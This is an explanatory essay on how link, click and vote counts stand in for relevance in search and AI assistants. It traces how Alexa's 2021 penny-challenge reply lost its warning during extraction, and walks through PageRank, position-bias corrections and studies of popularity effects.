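# Popularity signals as stand-ins for relevance, and how they carry viral harms into AI answers

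## What popularity signals are and how they reach an assistant's answer

A popularity signal is any count of attention that a computer system uses to rank or select content, such as links to a page, clicks on a search result, votes on a forum post, shares or views. Search engines have used these counts since the 1990s to estimate relevance, meaning how well content meets the need behind a request. Companies that train AI models use them to choose training text, and AI assistants that search the web get results ranked using them. The counts often work because people tend to link to and click on things they find useful. But people also pay attention to dangerous stunts and false cures, and a count doesn't show whether the content was useful or harmful.

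### The Alexa penny challenge

On 26 December 2021, Kristin Livdahl tweeted a screenshot of a reply that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, had given her ten-year-old daughter. The weather was bad, and the two had been doing physical challenges from a PE teacher on YouTube, according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*. The girl wanted another, and her request was "tell me a challenge to do", according to The Verge's *Alexa told a child to do potentially lethal ‘challenge’* (2021). Alexa said it had found something on the web, named the site ourcommunitynow.com, and read out instructions for pushing a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. This can cause electric shocks and fires. Livdahl shouted "No, Alexa, no!" and her daughter did not try it.

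Amazon's support account first replied to Livdahl with a link and a request to get in touch, The Jerusalem Post reported. Two days later, the company emailed her that its developers were working on the problem. Amazon told the BBC that the reply was an error and that "we took swift action to fix it". The fix seems to have worked for this request and similar ones. When XDA Developers published *Amazon Alexa’s web search results told a child to play*, the same words produced a generic error message. A writer at 9to5Mac tried similar requests and got a Fortnite game and a definition of the word "challenge".

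The text came from an article that Our Community Now, a Colorado news site, had published in January 2020 to warn parents about the stunt. The article called the challenge "stupid" and "disturbing", according to The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge*. Alexa's reply stopped after the instructions. In the wording quoted in Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug*, a sentence about sparks and instant internet fame came next, followed by a bracketed "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!"

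No public record shows which ranking signals led Alexa to use that article. Alexa reportedly relied on Microsoft's Bing for web searches, but XDA Developers found that Bing placed other articles and videos higher for the same request. A search made after the story broke cannot establish what Bing returned on the day, however. PhoneArena's *Kids and the potentially lethal Penny challenge* found that the site seemed minor and carried mostly copied stories. Neither finding fits the simple explanation that the page ranked first because it was heavily linked or clicked. More plausibly, popularity mattered earlier, when a local site wrote about the stunt because it had spread on TikTok.

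The evidence on how the warning got lost is better. *Modeling Context in Answer Sentence Selection Systems on a Latency Budget* (Han, Soldaini and Moschitti, 2021) came out eleven months before the incident and describes the standard way of finding a one-sentence answer on the web. Two of the three researchers worked at Alexa, and the third had been an intern there. A search engine fetches pages, up to 100 per question in the team's in-house test data. Software splits the pages into sentences, and a model scores each sentence against the question without using the rest of the page, which keeps the system fast. The paper does not document the live product, but a system built this way would treat the penny instructions as a good answer on their own.

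The same paper tested models that are given more of the page. On a public set of questions, the standard model put a correct sentence first 59.6% of the time, and a model also given the sentences just before and after did so 65.3% of the time. Even the second model's input would not have included the words "do NOT attempt this", which came two sentences after the instructions.

Later errors point to the same weakness. Nearly three years later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Alexa whether US regulators had said there was no scientific evidence that the disease mpox exists. Alexa said they had, and credited an Australian fact check that had found the opposite. In Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024), Amazon said such replies "were pulled out of context from their sources". The available evidence suggests that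 careless extraction explains the penny reply better than popularity does, though popularity may have helped Alexa find the page.

### Relevance, salience and suitability

Relevance is one of several things that matter about an answer. Salience is how much attention something is getting, regardless of its worth. Suitability is whether content is safe and appropriate for the person and the request. Content that has one of these qualities often has the others, so a measure of one can be mistaken for a measure of another.

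An early web experiment showed that a page can have many links pointing to it without being relevant to a query. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, the computer scientist Kleinberg gathered pages around the query "java" and ranked them by the number of links pointing to them. Two real Java sites came out near the top, but so did advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon's bookshop.

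Disapproval can also make a topic prominent. Android Police reported that #OutletChallenge trended on Twitter in early 2020 because fire departments were posting warnings under it. Know Your Meme's *Penny Challenge* reports that a news programme's YouTube video warning parents about the stunt drew over 1.6 million views in just under two years, while a compilation of the stunt posted on the same day drew about 267,000. YouTube had age-restricted the compilation, which probably reduced its views. A system that added up posts and views by topic would have counted those warnings as interest in the penny challenge.

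In the Alexa case, the suggested stunt was relevant but unsuitable. It is a physical challenge that takes a minute and needs only things found in most homes, so it is a good match for "tell me a challenge to do" on a rainy day, but it could kill a child who tries it. Suitability also depends on who is asking, which the request may not reveal. Heavy deadlifts, for example, are a reasonable challenge for a trained adult but a bad one for a ten-year-old.

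### From web page to answer

In 2021, Alexa found a passage and read it aloud. Most current assistants instead write their answers with a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The software picks the next piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Training gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers so that it assigns higher probabilities to the wording of real documents.

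A trained model can answer from training alone, but its knowledge stops at the date when its makers collected the text. Many assistants therefore add retrieval. The assistant sends the request, or a search query based on it, to a search index, and copies the passages it finds into the model's input before the model starts to write. Text from the web can thus shape an answer through training, months in advance, or through retrieval, at the moment of asking. In order, the steps are these:

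1. Crawling. A program downloads web pages and follows the links on them to find more. Links already matter here, because a crawler may never find a page that nobody links to.
2. Indexing. The search engine records which words appear on which pages, so that it can look up matches quickly. It can store counts of links and clicks alongside the words.
3. Ranking. The engine puts the matching pages in order. Links, clicks and trends all enter at this step.
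4. Choice of training text. Model makers keep only part of what crawlers collect. Some have kept pages that forum users voted up or that many other sites link to, and some use a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, often by their resemblance to a favoured sample.
5. Pretraining. The language model learns to predict the text that its makers kept. Popularity enters as repetition: a story that hundreds of sites copied may appear hundreds of times, unless someone removes the duplicates.
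6. Preference training. People rate or compare the model's answers, and further training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. These ratings are votes too, cast on answers instead of pages.
7. Retrieval. The assistant fetches pages for the request at hand and takes over whatever links, clicks and trends did to the search ranking. A second model, called a reranker, may reorder the pages.
8. Extraction. Software cuts passages out of the fetched pages. The penny warning disappeared at this step.
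9. Generation. The language model writes an answer from the passages, from its training, or from both. Amazon's researchers were moving this way in the year of the penny incident: Hsu, Lind and colleagues (2021), in *Answer generation for retrieval-based question answering systems*, proposed writing a new answer from the best candidate sentences where earlier systems had picked one.

Votes can also affect how often an assistant uses a stored answer. Amazon let customers submit answers to questions that Alexa could not handle, and Alexa used the higher-rated ones more often, according to The Independent. In 2019, the technology site VentureBeat found that inaccurate answers and company marketing had repeatedly got into Alexa's answers.

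A single burst of attention can count several times on its way to an assistant's answer. A viral story gains links, so crawlers find it and search engines rank it higher. Other sites copy it, so it makes up more of the training text. When someone later asks about the subject, retrieval fetches it again. The effect is stronger at some steps than at others, and at some steps there is little evidence for it.

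### Why open-ended requests are the exposed case

An open-ended request, such as "Tell me a challenge to do", has many acceptable answers, so popularity can influence the choice more than it can for a specific question, such as "What is the boiling point of water at sea level?" Kleinberg described the two kinds of query in terms of scarcity and abundance. Few pages contain the answer to a specific question, and the difficulty is finding them. A broad question has thousands of relevant pages, too many for anyone to read, so the search engine needs a criterion besides relevance to choose among them. Kleinberg used authority, judged from links.

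Such requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used another model to sort 37,426 messages that people had sent to a GPT-4 chatbot. It classed 26,070 as open-ended, about three times the 8,817 it classed as having a single right answer. The researchers had already narrowed the sample to short, non-toxic English messages from single-turn conversations, so the ratio may not hold for everything people ask. About 15% of the open-ended messages asked for ideas or brainstorming, as the girl's request did.

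A standard formula from search engineering shows how the second criterion takes over. Arguello, in *Document Priors*, a set of university lecture slides, derives it from Bayes' law. Let Q be the request and D a document. The probability that D is the right document, given Q, is

P(D|Q) = P(Q|D) × P(D) / P(Q)

P(Q) is the same for every document, so it cannot change their order, and dropping it leaves

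P(D|Q) ∝ P(Q|D) × P(D)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(Q|D) measures how well the document matches the request. P(D), the prior, is how much the system favours the document before it receives a request. If every document has the same prior, the match alone determines the order. Designers can also base the prior on almost anything, and Arguello suggests the document's share of all clicks, or its number of incoming links, blog comments or Twitter followers. A prior based on clicks can be very uneven. In AOL's search logs from 2006, Google's home page received about 2% of all clicks, while the addresses at the bottom of a list of more than 1.5 million had shares that round to zero.

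Suppose an assistant has three challenges to choose from, and past users clicked on them 10, 20 and 70 times. Their priors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The match scores below, for the girl's request and a narrower one, are invented. Each challenge's share is its match score times its prior, divided by the sum of these products for all three.

| Challenge | Prior | Match: "a challenge to do" | Share | Match: "an indoor balancing challenge" | Share |
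|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll over with a shoe on your foot | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.8 | 59% |
| Name a country for every letter | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.1 | 15% |
| Penny on the plug | 0.7 | 0.8 | 70% | 0.05 | 26% |

For the open-ended request, the match scores are equal, so the shares equal the priors. The shoe exercise would have to match seven times as well as the penny stunt to equal its share. It exceeds that threshold for the narrower request and wins despite having the fewest clicks. A system that reads out only its top result would give the penny stunt to every child who made the open-ended request, while one that draws answers at random in proportion to their shares would give it to seven in ten.

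Neither factor measures safety, though some ranking methods add a separate score for it. New content also ranks low. A fourth challenge posted this morning has no clicks, so its prior and its product are zero however well it matches. A common fix is to add one to every count, which would give the new challenge a prior of 1/104, or about 1%.

A language model does not store these two factors as separate numbers. The formula still describes its output, but the prior now means how probable training has made an answer in general. Models do strongly favour certain answers when many would be suitable. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and reported that the replies fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with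 15 newer models and instead found one dominant image and many rarer ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 replies and the weaver in 13.6%. Time drew some of the least varied replies of the twelve topics tested, so models probably favour one answer less strongly on most open-ended requests.

Neither study shows why the models favour the river. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies may train on overlapping data, or on text that other models wrote. The tail matters in practice because it means the models can produce other answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt, the replies became more varied without any retraining.

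## Links: how link counts rank pages and what they miss

A search engine can use links to set its prior, the score that favours some pages before anyone searches. The best-known method is PageRank. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page developed it at Stanford University and used it in the first version of Google. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) presents it as a measure of "the human interest and attention devoted to" web pages, which is close to a definition of salience. Brin and Page also expected the score to track quality, reasoning in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that Yahoo would probably not link to a bad page from its home page.

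### How PageRank works

A simple count gives every link the same weight. Under PageRank, a link is worth more if it comes from a page that has a high score itself, and less if that page also links to many others. Brin and Page explained the score with a "random surfer", an imaginary person who starts on a random page and keeps clicking on links, but sometimes gets bored and jumps to another random page. A page's PageRank is the probability that the surfer is on that page at any given moment:

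PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

PR(p) is the score of page p, and N is the number of pages. The sum, Σ, runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The damping factor, d, is the probability that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85. The first term is the score every page receives from random jumps, and the second is the score it receives through links.

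The 1998 paper gives the first term as 1 − d, without dividing it by N, but also states that the scores of all pages add up to one. That is true only if the term is divided by N, as it is in the slides *Googlearchy or Googlocracy?* by Menczer, Fortunato and colleagues. Leaving out the division makes every score N times larger but does not change the order of the pages.

In an example web of four pages, one page shows the penny stunt and links to a news report about it. The news report links to the stunt page and to a safety guide for parents. The guide and a fire department's page both link to the stunt page to show parents what to look out for. No other page links to the fire department's page.

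Each score depends on the others, so the software starts with a guess and improves it in rounds. Here every page starts at 0.25, and the first term is 0.15/4, or 0.0375. In the first round, the stunt page receives half of the news report's score, because the report has two links, and all of the guide's and the fire department's:

0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.25/2 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.57

The software calculates the other three scores in the same way and feeds all four into the next round.

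| Round | Stunt page | News report | Safety guide | Fire department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 11 and later | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The stunt page ranks first. The news report and the guide have one incoming link each, but the news report scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from the stunt page, which links to nothing else. On the real web, Brin and Page could calculate scores for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

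They also used the words of each link, known as anchor text, as a description of the page it points to. This helped with images and other files that contain no text. It also let their search engine return a page it had never downloaded, or even one that had never existed.

Kleinberg's method from the same period gives each page two scores. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. Software repeats the two sums, rescaling each time, until the scores settle. PageRank scores the whole web before anyone searches, whereas Kleinberg calculated hub and authority scores separately for each query, on a small collection of pages gathered for it. The method helps remove stray results like the ones for "java", because many pages linked to Amazon's bookshop but few of them also linked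 to the main Java sites.

### What Google does with links now

Google still uses PageRank, as one of many signals. The best public account of this comes from an antitrust case in which the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The US government and a group of states then asked the court to make Google share ranking data with competitors, so the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) had to describe what the data contained.

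The opinion compares a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, with layers of sub-signals beneath it. Some sub-signals are simple counts, and others come from machine-learning models. Quality and popularity are both top-level signals.

PageRank is an input to the quality score. One exhibit describes it as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source". The opinion does not explain how Google measures that distance, but the 1998 paper contains a possible method. Brin and Page noted that the surfer's random jumps could be limited to a chosen page or group of pages. Pages a few clicks from the chosen ones would then score better than pages far from them. Brin and Page thought this could make the system nearly impossible to mislead on purpose.

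Links seem to be a minor part of the quality score today. The court noted that even the plaintiffs appeared to accept that most of the score comes "from the webpage itself".

Less is known about the popularity signal. Two exhibits suggest that it uses visits in Google's Chrome browser and "the number of anchors", a count of links, which Google uses to promote well-linked documents. The plaintiffs offered no testimony about the signal, and the court refused to order Google to share it because the record was so uncertain. The evidence shows that link counts still matter to Google's ranking, but not how much. Quality and popularity also help determine how often Google crawls a page, and so how fresh its copy is.

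### What a link count misses

In the four-page example, two of the three links to the stunt page come from pages warning against the stunt, and the third comes from a news report. The stunt page ranks first anyway, because the formula has no term for the reason behind a link. It would still rank first, with a score of 0.38, if all the random jumps led to a trusted source, the fire department, because the fire department links to it. The fire department's own score would rise from 0.04 to 0.15. Anchor text could add to the problem, since a warning that links to the stunt page with the words "penny challenge" helps that page match a search for those words.

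Since 2005, website owners have been able to add a "nofollow" tag to links they do not want to endorse. The tag only helps if the people writing warnings use it. Google may also have unpublished ways of discounting such links.

The formula also treats a paid link like a free one. One link from the news report would more than triple the fire department's score, to 0.14, whether the news site's editor added it to help readers or sold it. Brin and Page wrote in 1998 that many companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. PageRank makes manipulation more expensive, because a buyer needs either a link from a high-scoring page or a great many links from ordinary ones.

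New pages rank low under link counts, as they do under click counts, because links take time to collect. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, by Pandey, Roy and colleagues, describes the correlation between popularity and quality as "very weak" for newly created pages. The paper proposes making the ranking partly random to give unknown pages some chance of being seen.

### Whether search makes popular pages more popular

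The disadvantage would grow over time if a high ranking produced links. People find the top page, some link to it from their own sites, and the new links keep it at the top. Frieze et al. (2007), in *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment*, call this a "virtuous circle of limelight".

In *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared both times. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained over 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none. However, links to the second-highest fifth grew by a larger percentage than links to the top fifth.

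These figures cannot show that search engines were responsible, because popular pages would also gain the most links if people found pages only by following links. Cho and Roy could not observe a web without search engines, so they compared two models. In the first, people only follow links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, defined as the share of web users who like it. In the second, people only use a search engine. Query logs from the search engine AltaVista suggested that a result's clicks are proportional to r^(−3/2), where r is its rank, and a large crawl suggested that r is proportional to P^(−3/2), where P is the page's PageRank. Together, these relationships make visits proportional to P^(9/4).

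If 90% of users like one page and 10% like another, the first gets 9 times as many visits under the link-following model and, because of the higher exponent, 140 times as many under the search model. Cho and Roy then considered a new page that nearly every visitor would like, but that only one user in 100 million liked at the start. The page took about 25 units of time to become popular when people followed links and 1,650 when they searched, 66 times as long.

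The second model assumes that everyone uses one search engine, which always returns the same pages in the same order, ranked purely by popularity. Cho and Roy accepted that this was unrealistic for search in general, but thought it reasonable for the results of a single query, such as "XML".

Two years later, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) tested the prediction against traffic data in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*. They collected link counts from Yahoo for 28,164 websites, most of them chosen at random, and traffic figures from the web-measurement service Alexa. If traffic is proportional to the number of links raised to some power, a higher power means that visitors favour well-linked sites more strongly.

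| Source of the estimate | Power | Traffic to a site with ten times the links |
|---|---|---|
| Model: people only follow links | 1 | 10 times |
| Model: people only search, with Fortunato and colleagues' exponents | 1.8 | 63 times |
| Model: people only search, with Cho and Roy's exponents | 2.25 | 178 times |
| Measured traffic | about 0.8 | about 6 times |

The measured figure fits only part of the data, but it is lower than all the predictions. Well-linked sites got more visitors than other sites, but fewer than they would have if people had never used search engines.

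Fortunato and colleagues explained this by the variety of things people search for. A page's position in search results depends only on the other pages that match the same query. A page about a rare tropical fish may rank low across the whole web and still come first for someone searching for that fish. When the researchers simulated 4.5 million queries that matched realistic numbers of pages, the simulated traffic closely followed the measured traffic over most of its range.

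The simulation also shows where this levelling effect stops. If every query matched one page in a thousand, roughly the thousand highest-ranked pages on the web would have the same chance of a click, but only the top ten would if every query matched one page in ten. *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, an earlier version of the paper by Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, estimated that the broadest real queries matched about one page in ten.

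The two studies therefore disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how many pages compete for the same request. Cho and Roy assume that everyone looks at one list, while Fortunato and colleagues assume that people look at millions of different ones. For web traffic as a whole, the second assumption is more realistic and fits the data better. But an open-ended request such as "tell me a challenge to do" matches many pages, and everyone who makes it may see the same few at the top. The entrenchment Cho and Roy described is most plausible for requests like this.

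The traffic study has its own weaknesses. The people who installed Alexa's toolbar may not have been typical web users. The traffic figures covered whole sites, while the link counts covered only their main pages. The study measured visits during only one period, so it could not follow sites as they gained links. Fortunato and colleagues suggested that the result might also arise because people don't bother to link to pages that anyone can find with a search engine.

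### Experiments with songs and votes

Nobody can rerun the history of the web to see whether different pages would have become popular, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran a similar experiment with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

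The popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. Different songs also succeeded in different worlds, although every world had the same songs and similar listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The songs people liked best without seeing counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

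This is better evidence of cause and effect than the web studies provide, because chance alone decided who saw the counts. As in Cho and Roy's model, everyone in a world chose from the same short list. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012), separating the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. They found that the counts affected only which songs people tried. If the same holds for web pages, a high ranking mostly brings a page more visitors, who then judge it for themselves.

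False counts can have lasting effects too. In *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers reversed the songs' true popularity for 12,207 participants. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a trial of more than 100,000 comments on a site similar to Reddit, in which Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments a single false vote. A false upvote led to more real upvotes, while a false downvote led to more downvotes that other users offset with upvotes.

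### When popularity helps

Popularity can also improve what people find. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) modeled when this happens in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, which represents how likely people are to choose it when they cannot see its popularity. At each step, a user chooses one item. With probability β (beta), the user chooses by popularity, and the item at popularity rank r has a chance proportional to r^(−α). Otherwise, each item's chance is proportional to its quality. The exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly the choices based on popularity favor the top items. In those choices, users pick the second item half as often as the first when α is 1, and a quarter as often when α is 2.

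The researchers ran the model 1,000 times for each setting, with a million choices per run, and measured the average quality of the chosen items. The average was about 0.67 when popularity had no influence, and fell to 0.5, the same as choosing at random, when popularity decided every choice. It was highest with α at 1 and popularity deciding about 40% of choices. Good items rise because some people choose on quality, and the ranking then directs other people to them. The ranking hardly favours good items if α is much lower, and if α is much higher, items that happen to lead early stay in front.

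Real searchers may concentrate their clicks on the top results more than this ideal. The AltaVista logs gave exponents of 1.5 to 1.6, and in that range the best weight for popularity is below 40%. Those logs are only a rough guide, because people also click on top results when those results are the most relevant. Clicks have remained concentrated at the top, though. *You are how (and where) you search?* used web-tracking data from Germany and Switzerland and found that the top five results attract around 90% of clicks.

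Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, model users who can recognise the best item only within a random subset. The model has a harmful regime and a benign one. In the benign regime, a small effort by users to tell good items from bad is enough to make the popularity ranking match the quality ranking exactly.

"Quality" has a narrow meaning in most of this work. For Nematzadeh and colleagues it is the chance that someone picks an item without knowing its popularity, for Cho and Roy it is the chance that a visitor likes a page, and for Salganik and colleagues it is a song's share of downloads when nobody sees the counts. All three measure appeal, which for songs is close to what a listener wants from a recommendation. But a video of a dangerous stunt can appeal to most people who watch it, so a ranking that perfectly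 reflected this kind of quality could still put it first.

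## Clicks: how user behaviour becomes a judgment of relevance

Clicks come from everyone who searches, not just the people who run websites and create links. A search engine stores clicks in a click log, which records each query, the results shown and what the user did with them. Each click is tied to a particular query, so it seems to be better evidence of relevance than a link. But people can only click on results they notice, and they choose before reading the page.

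### What eye tracking showed

In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues studied what clicks mean by comparing what people looked at on Google's results pages with what they clicked. A fuller account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), describes two rounds of the study. Students at Cornell University used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. In the first round, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. They mostly read from top to bottom and paid much less attention to results they had to scroll to reach.

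The first result might have been better, so the researchers changed the order of the results in the second round. This round produced usable recordings from 16 students. One group saw Google's normal results, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students noticed the changes. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked. The table combines the normal and swapped groups, and counts the searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results.

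| Summary the judges preferred | Clicked only the first result | Clicked only the second result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |
| No preference | 20 | 4 |

Even when the judges preferred the second result, the students clicked on the first more often. Joachims and colleagues called this "trust bias", because the students seemed to trust Google to put the best result first. Trust bias is one cause of position bias, the tendency of higher-placed results to get more clicks regardless of their merit.

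The last row, where the judges saw no difference between the two summaries, is the closest the study came to an open-ended request. In these 79 searches, the students clicked on the first result 20 times and the second 4 times. Some of the pairs may have been equally bad, because the students clicked on neither result in the other 55 searches. The numbers are small, and all ten questions asked for a specific page or fact.

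The quality of the results also affected clicks. When the results were shown in reverse order, students looked further down the page, and the average position of the results they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. The results they clicked were also worse, with an average rank from the judges of 2.45, compared with 2.10 in the normal group. A click therefore shows that a result looked better than the others the person noticed, and those may not have been very good.

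Joachims and colleagues proposed using clicks only to compare results with one another. If someone clicks on the first, third and fifth results, they probably saw the second and fourth and passed over them. The software can then infer that the third result is better than the second, and that the fifth is better than the second and fourth. In the first round, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The judges had seen only the summaries, so the figures show that clicks are a good guide to how promising a result looks, but they don't measure how useful the page is.

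### Correcting for position

Engineers can also estimate how much position affects clicks and remove the effect. The simplest method, the position-based model, treats a click as two events. The user has to see the result, and then has to find it attractive:

P(click) = P(result seen at that rank) × P(user finds it attractive)

Suppose a search engine shows page A 100 times at a rank that people see 90% of the time, and A gets 45 clicks. It shows page B 100 times at a rank that people see only 20% of the time, and B gets 14. Dividing each click rate by the chance of being seen gives the pages' attractiveness:

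A: 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50

B: 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70

The correction puts B first, although A got three times as many clicks. Training software can make the same correction by weighting each click, a method called inverse propensity scoring. A click on A counts as 1.11 clicks and a click on B counts as 5, for totals of 50 and 70.

Small errors in the viewing rates can change the order. If people actually see B's rank 30% of the time, B's score falls to 0.47 and A stays ahead. The problem is worse at rarely seen ranks, since one accidental click at a rank seen 2% of the time would count as 50 clicks. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) limited this effect by treating every rank as if people saw it at least 10% of the time.

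A search engine cannot track the eyes of all its users, so it has to estimate viewing rates from clicks, which it can do when the same page appears at different ranks for the same query. If a page gets 36 clicks per 100 showings at A's rank and 8 at B's, the difference must come from the rank, because the page is the same. The ratio of the clicks is 4.5, the same as the ratio of the viewing rates, 90% and 20%. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, changed the order of results on a major search engine to collect such data.

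The method fails if pages never change position. A page that always appears first and gets 45 clicks per 100 showings could have a viewing rate of 90% and an attractiveness of 0.5, or a viewing rate of 50% and an attractiveness of 0.9. Many companies use a type of model that learns one score for the page and another for its position. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) proved that this type of model can separate the two scores only if pages swap positions or if pages at different positions have similar features.

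The formula also assumes that position affects only whether people see a result. The Cornell students saw the top two results about equally often and still favoured the first, so a viewing rate calculated from clicks will partly measure trust. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) lists further biases that a correction for position leaves out, including selection bias, which arises because users cannot click on results the search engine never showed them.

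### What the correction leaves in

If A is a balancing exercise and B is the penny stunt, the correction moves the stunt to the top. Like the quality measures in the song experiments, the corrected score reflects appeal but not safety. It may not reflect usefulness either, since an attractive title can lead to a useless page.

Search engines often put words from the query in bold, which can make a result more attractive. In *Beyond position bias* (2010), Yue and colleagues ran A/B tests on Google, showing different users versions of a page with and without bold words in titles and summaries, and compared the click rates. Results with more bold words in their titles drew extra clicks. The bold type did not change the pages behind the links, so those extra clicks were not evidence of relevance.

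A search engine can catch some misleading titles by measuring how long people stay on a page. Suppose 30% of the people who click on B stay to read it, compared with 80% of those who click on A. Multiplying these shares by each page's attractiveness gives 0.21 for B and 0.40 for A, so A moves back to the top. However, reading time is an uncertain guide to relevance. Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which it indicated interest in news stories, and another in which it did not indicate relevance in searches because it varied between people and tasks. Reading time also doesn't measure whether a page is safe, since a child might watch a video of the penny stunt to the end.

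Health searches provide the best evidence that attractive results can be bad for people. In *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* (2013), Ryen White and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research studied what people clicked on after searching for symptoms. They looked for click inversions, pairs of results in which the lower one got more clicks. Position bias favours the higher result, so something else must have attracted the clicks. People were significantly more likely to click on results whose titles or summaries contained alarming terms such as "heart attack" or "medical emergency", wherever those results appeared, and spent longer examining them.

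These clicks could make search results more frightening than the facts justify. In earlier work, White and Horvitz found that 37% of the top 100 results for "chest pain" mentioned heart attacks, even though a heart attack is an unlikely cause. About a quarter of searchers said they had interpreted the order of results as a ranking of how likely each disease was. If a search engine learns from anxious clicks, alarming results will move up and more people will see them first.

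White and Horvitz believed this was already happening. Results whose summaries mentioned serious illnesses tended to rank near the top, and the summaries often did not match the pages. They attributed much of the high ranking to what the search engine had learned from clicks. This inference is reasonable, but ranking the same pages with and without click data would have tested it better. White and Horvitz suggested giving less weight to clicks that seem to come from health anxiety.

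Hope, like fear, can affect clicks. For *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), White surveyed searchers and had people label the results a search engine returned for health questions. He found that people prefer the answers "yes" and "it helps", and that search engines also favour pages reporting that a treatment works, even when the evidence is inconclusive or negative. In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Horvitz measured people's beliefs about treatments before, during and after a search, and took the correct answers from the Cochrane Collaboration's reviews of medical evidence. People's earlier beliefs still influenced what they believed after searching.

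*Belief Dynamics in Web Search* found that searching only slightly changed people's beliefs about the answers to yes-or-no medical questions that physicians had answered. It warns that these beliefs affect which results people choose, and that their combined choices can skew rankings learned from clicks. A false cure can gain rank this way without anyone trying to manipulate the search engine, because people who hope a treatment works click on pages that agree with them. Correcting for a result's position on the page does not remove this bias, because they prefer those pages wherever they appear.

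### How Google uses clicks

Google's click systems became public through the antitrust case. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described the data Google collects as including which link a user clicks, how long they hover over it, and how quickly they return from the page. Three systems use this data:

- **Navboost** records which results people clicked on for each query. A witness described it as "just a giant table". It covers 13 months of searches by users around the world, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.
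- **Glue** extends Navboost to the rest of the results page, including maps and images. Its data also includes each user's location, language and type of device, along with spelling corrections and time spent on the results page.
- **RankEmbed** is a machine-learning model that matches queries to pages by meaning. Google trains it on a share of 70 days of search logs, which the court redacted, and on scores from human raters.

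Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified about how Navboost works. Goodwin's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* reports that Navboost helps reduce a large number of matching pages to a smaller set, which other systems then rank. It cannot help a page that has no clicks. It is also only one of perhaps more than a hundred signals, so a page with many clicks will not necessarily rank first.

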